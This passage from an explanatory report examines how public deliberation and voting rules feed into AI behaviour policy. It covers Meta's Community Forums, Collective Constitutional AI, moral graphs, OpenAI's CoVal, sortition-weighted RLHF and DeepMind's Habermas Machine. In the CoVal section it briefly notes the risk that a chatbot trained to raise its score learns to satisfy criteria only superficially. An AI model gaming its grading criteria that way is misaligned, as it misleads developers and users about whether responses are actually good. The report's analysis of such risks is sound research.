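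Rafiee Rad and Roy (2021), in *Deliberation, Single-Peakedness, and Coherent Aggregation*, found a different difficulty in their simulations. Once people may rate two options as equally good, single-peaked preferences no longer guarantee consistent majorities. That requires a related pattern called single-plateaued preferences, in which someone can have several neighbouring favourites. Meta-agreement doesn't lead to this pattern in the way it was supposed to lead to single peaks. The simulated discussions still tended to bring preferences closer to it, which supports the mixed model. Labellers are also likely to report ties, since they often see little difference between two responses.

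However, when the simulated participants were strongly biased towards their opinions, discussion tended to create inconsistent majorities rather than remove them, whether or not the participants reached meta-agreement. Reversing the example of the 23 people shows how this could happen. If the four who rank C second heard a speaker call it evasive and moved it to last place, C's stable victory would become a cycle. The simulations don't measure how biased real participants are, but they suggest that organisers should care about whether people listen as well as whether they share a dimension.

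### Whether there are cycles to remove

A more basic objection is that discussion may solve a problem that rarely occurs. The standard estimates of how often majorities cycle assume that every ranking is equally likely. With three people and three options, 12 of the 216 possible combinations of rankings produce a cycle, or about 6%. The figure rises with more people or more options. But List points out that this assumption gives cycles their highest possible probability. If some rankings are even slightly more common than others, in a suitable pattern, the chance of a cycle falls towards zero as the group grows. Other patterns have the opposite effect, but List thinks they are more contrived.

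The deliberative polls support the objection. All 13 issues already had a Condorcet winner before anyone met, so discussion had no cycle to remove from the top of the ranking. But discussion changed the Condorcet winner on eight of the 13 issues, and someone who cares about informed judgement may find that more important than the increase in S.

List and colleagues accept that cycles may be rare, but they want to know why, and they value conditions that would prevent cycles in many possible circumstances. They also think a shared line makes the debate clearer and lets a group describe the winner as a compromise at the middle person's position. The second benefit may be more useful to a developer, who could use it to explain the result to the people who lost.

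Even Riker, a critic of voting, accepted that discussion could give voters a common view of the dimension at stake, though he expected this only on "issues of minor importance". List and colleagues reply that the effect appeared on issues that had received little attention, which can still be very important. People have probably debated how a chatbot should respond to questions about meat less than whether Australia should keep the monarchy, so discussion might have more effect on the chatbot question. List leaves open whether the effect extends to issues outside the study or to much larger groups.

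### Could chatbot responses lie on one line?

All 13 issues in the study had short, fixed lists of options, but labellers may compare many more. Ouyang and colleagues' labellers ranked up to nine responses at a time. Nine responses can be ranked in 362,880 ways, and only 256 of those fit any given line, so a line would fit most labellers only if their preferences followed a strong pattern. On the two issues in the polls that had five options, the best line fitted only about a third of the participants even after discussion.

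Responses also differ in several ways at once. Two answers about meat can vary in accuracy, length, tone and how readily they offer an opinion. Labellers who agree about opinions may disagree about length, so it may be impossible to arrange the responses along a single line that fits everyone's preferences. Nearly everyone prefers an accurate answer to an inaccurate one, so people disagree little about accuracy until they have to trade it against something else.

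Discussing before voting is more likely to work if people discuss a policy instead of individual responses. For example, a group could decide whether a chatbot that discusses contested moral questions should never give an opinion, give one only when the user asks, offer to give one, or always give one. These four degrees of openness resemble the options on tax sharing, where S rose most. If the group's preferences were single-peaked, the middle person's favourite would beat the other three, and the group could explain its choice as a point between restraint and candour.

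As with a jury's written principles, the developer would still have to apply the chosen policy to new responses, some of which would not fit any of the four descriptions. Curato and colleagues think discussion can also keep a vote stable by getting people to agree to limit new options. A group could limit its list of policies in this way, but the chatbot would keep producing new responses, and someone would have to decide where each kind belonged on the line.

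## Deliberative polls and citizens' juries held on AI behaviour

Since 2022, Meta has asked groups of ordinary people to discuss policies for its products in meetings it calls Community Forums. Meta says it first looked at models such as citizens' assemblies. It then worked with Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab, which James Fishkin directs, and used his deliberative poll. Four of these forums have dealt with AI.

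| Date | Subject | Participants | Countries |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | Chatbots | 1,545 | Brazil, Germany, Spain, United States |
| October 2024 | AI agents, which carry out tasks for a user | 887 | India, Nigeria, Saudi Arabia, South Africa, Turkey |
| November 2025 | AI agents, with five other companies | 503 | India, United States |
| November 2025 | AI wearables, such as smart glasses | 550 | India, United States |

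Participants discussed general policies, such as whether a chatbot should seem human. They did not compare individual responses as labellers do.

### A weekend of discussion in four countries

The 2023 forum is the most fully documented. *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis* (Chang, Ciesla and colleagues, 2024) describes it from recruitment to results. The polling firm YouGov interviewed 16,344 people from its online panels, whose members sign up voluntarily. About a third said they were interested in taking part. The organisers invited 3,974 of them and assigned another 1,502 to a control group, which was to answer the same surveys without briefings or discussions. In the end, 1,545 people took part, and 1,108 in the control group finished both surveys.

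The participants therefore made up about 9% of the people YouGov first interviewed. YouGov weighted their answers to match each country's population on traits such as age, gender and education, and Chang and colleagues think the results generalise to those populations. They may be too confident, because weighting on such traits can't correct for any unusual interest in AI among the participants. About 60% of the participants had already used ChatGPT or a similar chatbot.

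Participants received briefing materials and a list of 38 policy proposals, with arguments for and against. An advisory committee had checked the materials. On 28 and 29 October 2023, participants met by video in small groups. Meta describes the groups in its forums as having 8 to 10 members. Software moderated the discussions by managing the queue of speakers, prompting people who hadn't volunteered to talk, intervening when someone was uncivil and moving the group on to the next proposal. Each group also agreed on questions for panels of experts with competing views. The event was in effect four deliberative polls, because people in each country met separately in their own language.

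The groups had only two days for 38 proposals. Even if they had talked for 16 hours without hearing from experts, they would have had about 25 minutes per proposal. A citizens' jury that met for newDemocracy's minimum of 40 hours would usually consider a single question.

### Where opinion moved and where it split

Participants rated most proposals from 0 (strongly oppose) to 10 (strongly support). The table gives the percentage in favour of four proposals before and after the discussions.

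| Proposal | Brazil | Germany | Spain | United States |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbots should use past conversations even if the user isn't informed | 42 → 30 | 34 → 25 | 45 → 38 | 44 → 34 |
| They should use them if the user is informed and can see and delete them | 77 → 83 | 78 → 81 | 75 → 88 | 67 → 78 |
| Chatbots should be human-like | 48 → 48 | 42 → 40 | 38 → 54 | 39 → 43 |
| If users are informed, all chatbots should be able to respond in ways some people find offensive | 56 → 50 | 41 → 42 | 48 → 51 | 45 → 51 |

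Participants' average rating of the first proposal fell in all four countries. In the United States, it fell by 0.97 points, from 5.11 to 4.15. The average in the control group, whose members only answered surveys, fell by 0.37 points, so the forum may have caused about 0.60 points of the participants' drop. The equivalent figures were 1.15 in Brazil, 0.49 in Spain and 0.46 in Germany. The figures for every country except Germany were statistically significant.

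Chang and colleagues made this calculation for 36 proposals in each country. Of the 144 comparisons, 30 were statistically significant, about 23 more than would be expected by chance. The number per country ranged from 4 in the United States to 11 in Spain. The German figures need the most caution, because participants and the control group there already differed significantly on 13 proposals before the forum, by up to 1.1 points.

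Even when discussion doesn't change the average answer, the result can be useful to a developer. Chang and colleagues point out that people who keep an opinion after hearing the arguments against it have made a considered judgement too. Discussion also left fewer people without a view. The share answering "don't know" on whether chatbots should be human-like fell in every country, and in Brazil it fell from 11% to 3.5%.

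These newly decided people did not all join the same side. Spanish participants moved towards human-like chatbots by 16 percentage points, while in Germany the share against them rose from 37% to 45%. In Brazil the average rating barely changed, but men and women moved apart, and the gap between them grew from 0.7 points to 1.4. (Chang and colleagues give these figures as percentages of support, but they match the country's average rating multiplied by ten, and not the 48% in favour.)

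Spanish participants became more divided over the proposal about offensive responses. The share in favour rose from 48% to 51% and the share against rose from 28% to 34%, as people left the middle of the scale or stopped answering "don't know". The average rating hides this change because it hardly moved, from 5.41 to 5.35.

### The forums on agents and wearables

The 2024 forum used much the same design in five new countries. Participants discussed 19 proposals, and a control group of 1,033 people took only the surveys, according to Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis* (2025). The discussions took place in English, Hindi, Turkish or Arabic. Participants preferred agents that let users choose what the agent remembers over agents that remember by default or ask only once, according to *Deliberative Democracy and the Ethical Challenges of Generative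 AI*, from Stanford's Center on Democracy, Development and the Rule of Law. They also wanted agents to tell users when the agents were detecting emotional cues.

In November 2025 Cohere, Oracle, PayPal, DoorDash and Microsoft joined Meta for what Stanford called an industry-wide forum. The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *People Shaping AI* reports that the 503 participants favoured using agents for low-risk tasks and were cautious about medical and financial ones. They were more open to the riskier uses if the agent needed the user's approval before completing an action. They also preferred an agent that asks users about their cultural norms to one that assumes them. A developer could turn either preference into a fairly specific instruction.

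The wearables forum also met in November 2025, and Stanford released its findings in June 2026. The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab gives figures in its report on the American half for three possible ways of determining what AI glasses record.

| Proposal | In favour | Against | Average rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| The glasses decide for themselves | 18% → 16% | 55% → 73% | 3.1 → 2.4 |
| The glasses decide, but ask permission first | 41% → 46% | 29% → 33% | 5.6 → 5.6 |
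| The glasses record only when the user tells them to | 73% → 86% | 9% → 3% | 7.9 → 8.6 |

Participants became more united about the two extreme options but remained divided over the compromise, where both sides grew because fewer people answered "don't know". The lab surveyed a control group here too, but it reports only how similar the two groups were beforehand, so the table doesn't separate the effect of the discussions from changes that would have happened anyway.

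Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *Deliberative Democracy Lab Releases Findings on Public Attitudes Toward AI Wearables* reports that American participants wanted individuals to decide how to use the glasses in public, while Indian participants slightly preferred that governments decide. Averaging the two countries' responses would hide that difference, and a company selling the same product in both would still have to decide how to handle it.

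### The count at the end of a forum

None of the forums asked participants to agree. Each person answered the final survey alone, and the organisers combined the answers. For the 2023 ratings, the calculation was in essence a weighted average:

average = (w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ) / (w₁ + w₂ + … + wₙ)

Here x is a person's rating from 0 to 10 and w is the weight YouGov gave that person to make the sample match the population. The organisers also reported the weighted share of people for and against each proposal. Both calculations are aggregation rules, so the forums follow the mixed model.

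The two rules can give different results for the same answers. After the discussions, 43% of American participants wanted chatbots to be human-like and 39% did not, yet the average rating was 4.91, slightly on the opposing side of the midpoint. Before the discussions, the human-like side had led by less than one percentage point and the average had been 5.09, so its lead grew while the average fell. This can happen when opponents feel more strongly than supporters, because someone who moves from 3 to 0 lowers the average but was already counted as an opponent. The changes are small enough to be due to chance, but a developer who wanted a yes or no from the Americans would have had to choose a rule.

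The choice of rule also mattered when the forum asked how often a chatbot should tell users that they are talking to a bot.

| How often to tell users (United States) | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| With every response | 34% | 19% |
| Periodically | 27% | 37% |
| When they first register | 30% | 39% |
| Never | 6% | 3% |

The most popular option changed from "with every response" before the discussions to "when they first register" afterwards, although neither had a majority. The options can be ordered by how often the reminder appears, and the median participant chose "periodically" both times. If preferences were single-peaked, the 19% who wanted a reminder with every response would have preferred periodic reminders to a single notice, and "periodically" would have beaten "when they first register" by 56% to 42%. The survey recorded only one choice per person, so it can't confirm this.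 A developer who adopted the most popular answer might have chosen a policy that most participants liked less than periodic reminders.

### What a citizens' jury would have produced

A citizens' jury asked the same questions would have written its own answer. A juror who disliked human-like chatbots might have accepted them if they regularly reminded users what they were, and the jury could have combined both ideas in one recommendation. Participants in the forums could make that argument to their group, but in the survey they could only rate the listed proposals. A majority in every country supported making chatbots as human-like as possible with the user informed, but participants could rate that proposal only because the organisers had thought of it in advance.

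The two methods also set different standards for success. Under newDemocracy's 80% threshold for a final decision, the proposal that chatbots may use past conversations if users can see and delete them would have passed in Brazil, Germany and Spain. It would have failed in the United States with 78%, though no proposal had more support there. The simple proposal that chatbots should be human-like would have failed everywhere. Under the majority voting that many citizens' assemblies use, it would have passed only in Spain. A jury might have reached more agreement than these figures suggest, because its members can keep rewording a proposal until more of them accept it.

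A jury's report can also give the minority's reasons, whereas a deliberative poll shows how large the minority is. For example, 45% of German participants opposed human-like chatbots, but the figures alone don't show why. Some may have feared that users would be deceived and others may have found such chatbots irritating, and a developer would respond differently to each concern. Organisers can recover some of the reasons from discussion transcripts, as Stanford did in its report on wearables.

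A jury has to be small enough to draft a document together, whereas the 2023 forum had more than 300 participants in each country. To get both a jointly written text and a large sample, organisers could have a jury draft proposals and participants in a deliberative poll judge them, but the poll's result would still be a count of individual responses.

### What the companies did with the results

Before the 2023 forum, Meta wrote in *Bringing People Together to Inform Decision-Making on Generative AI* (2023) that the results would give it insight into how people want models to behave and would "inform future product and policy considerations". When the results came out, Meta's governance director, Jennifer Broxmeyer, wrote in *Leading the Way in Governance Innovation With Community Forums on AI* that teams had been reviewing them because they could help in planning future work. Both statements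 describe the forum's influence only in general terms, and Meta could have made them whatever the participants had concluded.

Meta later made more specific claims in *Our 2023 Community Forum on Generative AI*: the results guided transparency features such as user notifications, informed its strategy on what chatbots remember, and helped a team decide to give AI agents a more neutral default. The last claim comes closest to describing how a model behaves. But a developer can often change a default by giving a finished chatbot written instructions, without collecting new preference labels or training a new reward model.

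All three claims also come from Meta itself. An outsider would need to know what the teams had planned before the forum to check them, because the participants' preferences might already have matched those plans. The clearest example of a product change comes from an earlier forum on bullying in virtual worlds, which had over 6,000 participants. Meta says this forum played a direct role in its decision to add mute assist, a tool based on automatic speech detection. This feature has little to do with how a language model answers questions.

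Meta's *Our 2024 Community Forum on Generative AI* and *2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents* present findings from the later forums on AI agents but don't name any resulting change. The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab reports that Cohere's chief AI officer, Joelle Pineau, said the 2025 results underscored the importance of security, privacy and safeguards, which were already among the company's key focus areas. She doesn't mention anything that Cohere changed in that statement.

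None of these forums has a documented link to a reward model. Participants did not produce preference labels, and neither Meta nor Stanford describes converting the participants' ratings into training data. The forums show that companies can organise large discussions about AI behaviour, but not whether discussion improves a reward model.

Companies also choose how to summarise the results. Broxmeyer wrote that the deliberations increased support for using past conversations as long as users are informed. Chang and colleagues report that support for that proposal fell slightly in Brazil and Germany, and that participants' ratings rose significantly compared with the control group's only in Spain. Support for the version that also lets users delete their history rose in all four countries. Broxmeyer added that participants' perspectives changed by as much as 20.5% on some questions. That figure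 matches the increase in German participants who correctly answered a factual question about what chatbot hallucination means. National opinion on the proposals changed by at most about 16 percentage points.

### Who chose the questions

A company that sponsors a forum can influence its results by helping to decide what people discuss, even if it doesn't interfere in the discussion. Meta selected the four countries for the 2023 forum. It also chooses the topics, which it says should be significant, difficult and broad enough to have several possible solutions. These criteria are sensible, but they leave Meta free to avoid a topic that might embarrass it. Several of the 2023 proposals concerned whether a chatbot should use someone's past conversations to improve that person's experience. None of the 36 proposals in the comparison with the control group concerned whether Meta could use the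 same conversations to sell advertising or train new models. Participants could insist on being informed about personalisation, but they could not say in the survey that another use of their data mattered more.

The briefing can also matter. In the forums of 2023 and 2024 and the American wearables forum, participants in all ten national samples finished with a more positive view of AI's effect on their lives. In the United States, the share who saw a positive effect rose from 50% to 54% in 2023 and from 38% to 47% in 2025. People might have become more positive because they learned what the technology can do, and many 2023 participants tried a chatbot around the time of the forum. But a critic could reasonably ask whether materials prepared with an AI company's help would be as likely to make people more negative.

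The organisers have several safeguards against this. Stanford runs the discussions and publishes the results, advisory committees check the briefings, and participants write the questions put to experts. Involving six companies in the industry-wide forum also makes it harder for one to shape the agenda alone, although all six may prefer to avoid the same topics. The forum's reviewers included the Center for Democracy and Technology, the Collective Intelligence Project and academics in India. The Collective Intelligence Project was not a complete outsider, as it had also advised the group of companies, according to Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *Industry-Wide Deliberative Forum Invites Public to Weigh In on the Future*.

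Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *Meta and Stanford’s Deliberative Democracy Lab Release Results from Second Community Forum* lists further changes that Stanford and Meta announced in 2025 after hearing feedback. Meta would disclose more about how it used the results, and Stanford would hold calls with participants from every forum since 2022 to tell them what had happened. Meta would also support independent researchers from around the world who would evaluate the data and publish papers. Outside researchers could check whether the conclusions follow from the answers, but they would have no data on questions that participants weren't asked.

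The moderating software deserves similar scrutiny, since it guides every group through the agenda. The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab reports that in the American wearables forum, over 90% of participants agreed that the platform gave everyone an opportunity to take part, but 20% agreed that it sometimes tried to influence the group's opinions. That 20% may have been reacting to the platform's built-in prompts to consider opposing arguments. Before the forum, Meta's AI experts had begun research with Stanford on using AI to summarise themes during the discussions, which could give the software more influence over what participants hear.

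Participants don't always give the answers a sponsor might like. At the wearables forum, the organisers asked whether companies should decide how people use AI glasses in public, and after the discussions 63% of the American participants opposed this and 24% supported it. They could reject the idea because the organisers had included it in the survey. A simple further safeguard would be to let participants add their own proposals before the final survey, as Pol.is users already can.

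## How public input has been turned into training data, and where each design counts

Other projects have brought public input closer to training than Meta's forums did. In one, researchers trained a chatbot on principles that members of the public had written. People in each project still disagreed at the end, so somebody had to choose a rule for combining their answers into a single result. That rule can be hard to spot because it may be a cut-off score or a set of weights instead of a ballot.

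### Principles chosen by agreement across groups

In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project had 1,002 Americans help write a constitution for a chatbot. Huang, Siddarth and colleagues (2024), in *Collective Constitutional AI*, believe the result was the first language model fine-tuned on principles collected from the public. The participants roughly matched US adults on age, gender, income and region. The organisers admitted only people who had recently read about generative AI and discussed it, because participants in an unfiltered pilot had been confused and sent in off-topic statements.

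Participants used a version of Pol.is, where they could agree with a statement, disagree or pass. They had to vote on 30 statements before adding their own. They contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes, or about 38 each. (Huang and colleagues give an average of 34 votes per person, but that is the average per statement.) After moderators removed duplicates, nonsense and requests that training could not meet, 275 statements remained.

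Huang and colleagues call Pol.is a platform for online deliberation, but by List's definition the exercise was closer to a vote than a deliberation, though one in which anyone could add to the ballot. Participants could respond to an idea by voting on it or writing another, but they could not question an idea's author or answer an objection.

To choose among the statements, the researchers first had software sort participants into groups that voted alike. It found two. They then gave each statement s a score called group-aware consensus:

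GAC(s) = P(agree | group A) × P(agree | group B)

Each factor is the estimated chance that a random member of the group agrees with the statement. If 90% of one group and 80% of the other agree, the score is 0.72. If 98% of one group and 50% of the other agree, it is 0.49. The sizes of the groups don't enter the formula, so a group of 200 people has as much influence as a group of 800. This protects a minority that forms a group of its own, but it doesn't help people whose objections are spread across both groups. Adding groups lowers the score, so a statement that 90% of each group supports scores 0.81 with two groups and would score 0.66 with four.

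The researchers chose the cut-off mainly to match the length of Anthropic's existing constitution, not to require a particular level of agreement. That constitution contained 95 distinct ideas, so they took the highest-scoring public statements until they also had 95, because they thought a constitution of similar length was more likely to train well. The resulting threshold was 0.723, so a statement with 90% support in one group and 80% in the other would have just missed it.

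Most statements had broad support, with a median score of 0.70, and the rule excluded the rest. One rejected statement would have put the common good ahead of individual rights, and another would have put individual liberty ahead of collective welfare. The finished constitution doesn't settle which comes first, so when they conflict, an AI grader has to rely on whichever other principles seem relevant. For the two answers about eating meat, one principle favours "balanced and objective information that reflects all sides of a situation", so the grader would probably choose the neutral answer.

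Staff then merged similar statements and reworded each one as an instruction beginning "Choose the response that". An idea therefore became a single principle whether it came from 50 people or one. In Anthropic's post about the experiment, *Collective Constitutional AI*, the team says that keeping the duplicates would in some sense have preserved majority opinion better, and that it isn't sure it made the right choice. Huang and colleagues left the model to handle conflicts between principles.

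The grader's choices between pairs of responses served as training labels, as in ordinary Constitutional AI. These labels covered only harmlessness; existing human labels covered helpfulness. The researchers at first gave the harmlessness data so much weight that early versions of the model answered "hey" by apologizing for their previous harmful responses. They reduced the weight until the model behaved sensibly. Participants had no vote on this weight, although it helped determine how strongly their principles affected the model.

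The team also trained a second model that differed only in using Anthropic's constitution. The two scored about equally on tests of language and mathematics, but the model with the public's constitution showed less bias in all nine social categories of a standard test. When asked whether the moon landing was faked, the public's model explained why scientists think the landing was real, while the other refused to answer. This difference fits the public's emphasis on objectivity, but Huang and colleagues did not directly measure how well either model followed its constitution.

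### Votes on which value is wiser

Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024), in *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, object that many of the statements people approved on Pol.is, such as "The AI should be fun" and "The AI should always do the right thing", are not values. They wanted people to vote on something more specific. An OpenAI grant supported their project.

They borrow the philosopher Charles Taylor's definition of values as criteria that people use in making choices and that are not merely instrumental. Someone choosing a restaurant for a reunion with a close friend might want it to be open and quiet enough for an intimate conversation. Only the intimacy is something the person cares about for its own sake.

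A representative sample of 500 Americans considered three deliberately divisive prompts, including one from a Christian girl asking whether to have an abortion. A chatbot asked each participant what a good response should pay attention to, and the answers were turned into a values card, a short description of what matters to that person in that situation. For the abortion prompt, one person might want the response to help the girl make her own choice without imposing an agenda, while another might want it to help her find people with more life experience. Neither card is for or against abortion, so people who disagree about abortion could still agree on which card is wiser.

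Participants then saw a situation and two cards, each describing a value, and said which value was wiser in that situation. Their judgements form what Klingefjord and colleagues call a moral graph, in which each link runs from one card to another that people considered wiser in the same context. Values from people with relevant experience, such as women who had sought advice about abortion, often ranked highest even though nobody had identified those people as experts. Ordinary labels might have hidden this knowledge, because they record which response people like and not whose reasons they come to respect.

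Of the participants, 89.1% felt well represented, and 89% thought the final graph was fair even if their own value had not come out as the wisest. According to *OpenAI x DFT*, the project's own report, 71% said the process had clarified their thinking, and 75% gained substantial respect for people across the political divide. These figures are encouraging, given that participants talked only with a chatbot and saw one another's views on cards. However, they measure how people felt about the process and don't show how a chatbot trained on the result would behave.

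Klingefjord and colleagues left that training to future work. The training might require another rule, because pairwise judgements about wisdom can form a cycle, just as majority preferences can. A developer would also have to decide what to do when two cards apply and nobody has compared them.

### Rankings, reasons and an internal review

OpenAI has collected both labels and the reasons for them. *Collective alignment* (2025) reports that the company asked about 1,000 people in 19 countries to judge responses to prompts on which reasonable people might disagree. All participants could read English, and about a third lived in the United States. For each prompt, they ranked four responses, explained their ranking and rated written criteria for a good answer. They worked alone, without discussing the prompts.

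OpenAI compared participants' views with its Model Spec, the document that sets out how its models should behave. Since few people would read the whole document, the researchers had a language model rank the same responses according to the Spec. Participants agreed with the model's rankings about 80% of the time. Most disagreements were about political content, sexual or graphic material, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

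The researchers tried two ways to turn these gaps into amendments. In the automated version, a model proposed changes to the Spec and kept those that brought its rankings closer to the participants', so their rankings worked as votes on wording they had never seen. In the other version, a researcher read the responses and drafted changes, and a model checked whether participants' written reasons supported them. OpenAI did not ask participants whether the final proposals matched what they meant.

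Company staff then reviewed the proposals, adopting some, postponing others and setting others aside for reasons of principle or feasibility. They considered risks that someone judging one response at a time had no reason to think about, such as the possibility that a permissive rule could make mass political manipulation easier. Checking for such risks is reasonable, but it means the public's rankings influenced what the company discussed without binding it. OpenAI thinks people need more context and time to deliberate before it makes more consequential changes.

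In January 2026 the company released the written criteria from this study. In *CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026), participants rated six ready-made criteria for each prompt from −10 (avoid this) to 10 (do this), and could add their own. After cleaning, the dataset contained 986 prompts and about 15,000 criteria. Unlike a preference label, a criterion can show why someone prefers a response. For example, on a prompt about whether a universal basic income would help the US economy, participants wanted the response to include evidence from real trials and not to hint that poorer people are lazy.

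A score still requires a rule. In the full version of the data, a response earns points for each criterion it satisfies:

points = (average rating) × (number of people who rated it)^(1/4)

The researchers add up a response's points and divide by the highest total it could achieve. Each criterion is worth its average rating multiplied by the fourth root of the number of people who rated it, so for the same average, more raters add weight, but slowly. If 16 people give a criterion an average rating of 5, it is worth 5 × 2 = 10 points. A criterion that one participant wrote and rated at 10 is also worth 10 points. Nobody else could rate it, because participants did not see one another's additions. Averaging also hides disagreement. If eight people rate a criterion at 10 and eight at −10, it is worth nothing, as if all 16 had been indifferent.

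The full dataset keeps criteria that contradict each other, so often no response could satisfy them all. Hitzig and colleagues therefore made a shorter version, CoVal-core, with a language model's help and human review. They rewrote every criterion as something a response should do, merged those that overlapped, and selected up to four compatible criteria with the highest average ratings. When two criteria conflicted, they normally kept only the one with the higher average. They acknowledge that CoVal-core often reflects the dominant views among their participants.

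One prompt came from a manager who wanted to avoid hiring women without being sued. On average, participants supported both a clear moral objection and a neutral tone that didn't scold the user, but neither criterion was kept in its original form. Under the core version, a response should warn about legal penalties, challenge sexist stereotypes, mention the advantages of women in leadership, and avoid encouraging job advertisements aimed only at men. Most participants could probably accept this list, but it doesn't settle whether a chatbot should condemn the manager.

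To test the scores, the researchers asked 982 people, 297 of whom had not taken part before, to rank new responses to 140 of the prompts. In these individual rankings, the response with the higher score beat the other a little over 60% of the time. The researchers also built a single ranking for the whole crowd by averaging each response's position across participants, which is another form of the Borda count. The core scores put about 76% of pairs in the same order as this ranking. The scores may predict the crowd's ranking better than they predict individuals' rankings partly because averaging has already removed much of the disagreement.

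Hitzig and colleagues present CoVal mainly as a diagnostic tool and report no model trained on it. They warn that a chatbot trained to raise its score might learn to meet the criteria only superficially. In *Navigating the Conceptual Multiverse*, Ye, Huang and colleagues (2026) used CoVal's format, in which people rank or rate four sample answers, as a baseline for a method that asks people to work through the decisions behind an answer.

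### A panel that supplies the labels or sets their weights

A developer could keep ordinary preference labels and change whose labels count. Sana, Wu and Wells (2026), in *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF*, borrow the lottery that selects citizens' assemblies. People who volunteer to label responses rarely match the population, so after they have labelled responses alone, the lottery draws a representative panel from them. Only the panel's labels enter training, and its members never meet.

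The organisers set quotas for traits such as age, gender and education. Many panels may meet the quotas, and the lottery gives each some chance of being drawn. An algorithm sets these chances to make the least likely person's chance of being selected as high as possible, then does the same for the next least likely, and so on. Two people with the same traits always have the same chance of being selected.

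Sana and colleagues use the lottery in two ways. Under the hard panel, they draw one panel of k people and discard everyone else's labels. Under the soft panel, they keep all the labels and weight each person by their chance of selection. The quantities that training minimises are

hard panel: (1/k) × the sum of Lᵢ over the k panel members

soft panel: (1/k) × the sum of πᵢLᵢ over everyone in the pool

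Here Lᵢ is the average penalty on person i's labels and πᵢ is the chance that the lottery selects that person. Averaging each person's penalties stops somebody who labelled 200 pairs from having more influence than somebody who labelled 20. Person i's penalty enters the hard-panel sum with probability πᵢ, so averaging that sum over all possible panels gives the soft-panel formula.

Suppose the 100 people who judged the answers about meat include 80 people under 40 and 20 older people, while the population is split evenly between these age groups. A representative panel of 20 needs ten from each. A younger person's chance of selection is 10/80, or 0.125, and an older person's is 10/20, or 0.5. Weighting labels by these chances makes each older person's labels count four times as much. If 56 of the younger people and four of the older people prefer the neutral answer, it has 60% support in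 the pool. Weighting lowers this to (56 × 0.125 + 4 × 0.5)/20, or 45%, so the straight answer wins.

Sana and colleagues tested sortition on the PRISM dataset, which records the traits of its 1,394 raters. They set quotas for seven traits to match US adults, and the largest panel that could meet them had 145 members. They trained versions of Llama, Meta's family of open models, using direct preference optimisation. This technique trains the chatbot on preference labels without first fitting a separate reward model, although its penalty has the same logistic form as the one used to fit reward models. The penalties for all the labels are still added together, so conflicting labels partly offset one another. Sortition therefore changes whose preferences are included but combines them in much the same way.

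To compare the models, the researchers turned to the constitution from Anthropic's public exercise. They had GPT-5.2, an OpenAI model, write 40 questions for each of 75 clauses, and then rank the models' answers five times per question. For the largest Llama model, with 8 billion parameters, the results were:

| Comparison | How often the judge preferred the first model |
|---|---|
| Hard panel against all raters, unweighted | 61.8% |
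| Hard panel against PRISM's own US sample of 230 people | 57.6% |
| Soft panel against all raters, unweighted | 52.0% |

All three results were statistically distinguishable from 50%. The models ranked in the same order under Borda, Bradley–Terry and several other ways of combining the judge's rankings. The order also held for two smaller Llama models.

The hard panel did much better than the soft one, even though the two have the same target on average over many draws, so the gap may reflect something besides representation. The hard-panel model trained on only 5,737 pairs, compared with 57,750 for the full pool. Because all the models trained for the same number of steps, it went through each pair about 20 times instead of twice. When Sana and colleagues shortened its training to compensate, it still came first, but its lead shrank a little. They also drew only one panel for this test,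 and another draw might have done better or worse.

Only 56 of the panel's 145 members were based in the United States, because the researchers matched US proportions of each trait without requiring US residence. The clauses in the test had also passed a threshold for agreement across groups, so the results provide little evidence about questions that divide Americans.

Someone also has to choose which traits the panel is matched on. Political views were not among the seven, so the panel could match the country on religion and education and still lean to one side politically. Bachmann and colleagues argue that decisions about how much weight each group deserves should be democratic, and suggest a deliberative council with expert advisers. The council would discuss the weights, and a rule would then apply them to labels from people who had not deliberated.

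### An election inside a tool for reaching agreement

The designs so far use people's judgements to influence a chatbot. Researchers at DeepMind have used similar methods to help groups of people agree. Their first system, described in *Fine-tuning language models to find agreement among humans with diverse preferences* (Bakker, Chadwick and colleagues, 2022), wrote statements that a small group might endorse. It based each statement on the members' written opinions about a question, such as whether to lower speed limits. The researchers recruited 3,211 people in the UK and organised them into 746 groups.

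Bakker and colleagues trained their reward model to take a person's written opinion as an additional input and predict how much that person would agree with a statement. They learned this from people's ratings of earlier drafts. For each question, a language model wrote 16 candidate statements, the reward model predicted each member's agreement with each candidate, and a formula combined the predictions:

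W = [(u₁^(1−α) + … + uₙ^(1−α))/n]^(1/(1−α))

Here uᵢ is the predicted agreement of member i, and α sets how much the formula favours the least satisfied members. At α = 0, the formula gives the ordinary average. As α grows, the result approaches the score of the person who agrees least. (At α = 1, where the expression is undefined, the researchers use the geometric mean.) Suppose three members would give one statement 7, 7 and 2, and another 5, 5 and 5. The average favours the first statement, by 5.3 to 5, while a rule that counts only the least satisfied member favours the second, by 5 to 2. Developers can change the formula without retraining anything because it is separate from the reward model.

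In tests, people preferred the system's statements more than 70% of the time over those of a language model that had only received instructions, and more than 65% of the time over the best opinion written by a group member. When the researchers secretly left out some members' opinions, those members were more likely to dissent, which suggests the statements depended on what people wrote. Changing α made no reliable difference to the average or the lowest rating. The choice of rule may matter less when the candidate statements are fairly similar, though the experiment doesn't show that this was the reason.

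In one example of such agreement, two participants thought current speed limits were mostly fine, while a third wanted lower limits to reduce pollution and deaths. The system's statement said that current limits are appropriate, called for stricter enforcement near places such as schools, and proposed educating drivers about fuel use and pollution. It included the third person's concerns but adopted the majority's position on whether to lower the limits.

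The Habermas Machine followed in 2024. Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?*, describe how it added criticism and revision, and replaced the welfare formula with a vote over rankings. Adding up scores assumes that one person's 6 means the same as another's, and it may reward people who exaggerate. Combining their account with details from Chooi, Gölz and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives*, the procedure is as follows:

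1. Members of a small group each write a short opinion, for example on whether to lower the voting age to 16.
2. A language model drafts 16 group statements. A reward model predicts how each member would rank them, and a voting rule picks a winner. The machine repeats this until it has four winners.
3. The members rank the four statements themselves, and the same voting rule picks one.
4. The members write criticisms of that statement. The machine drafts revised versions, and the members rank those too.
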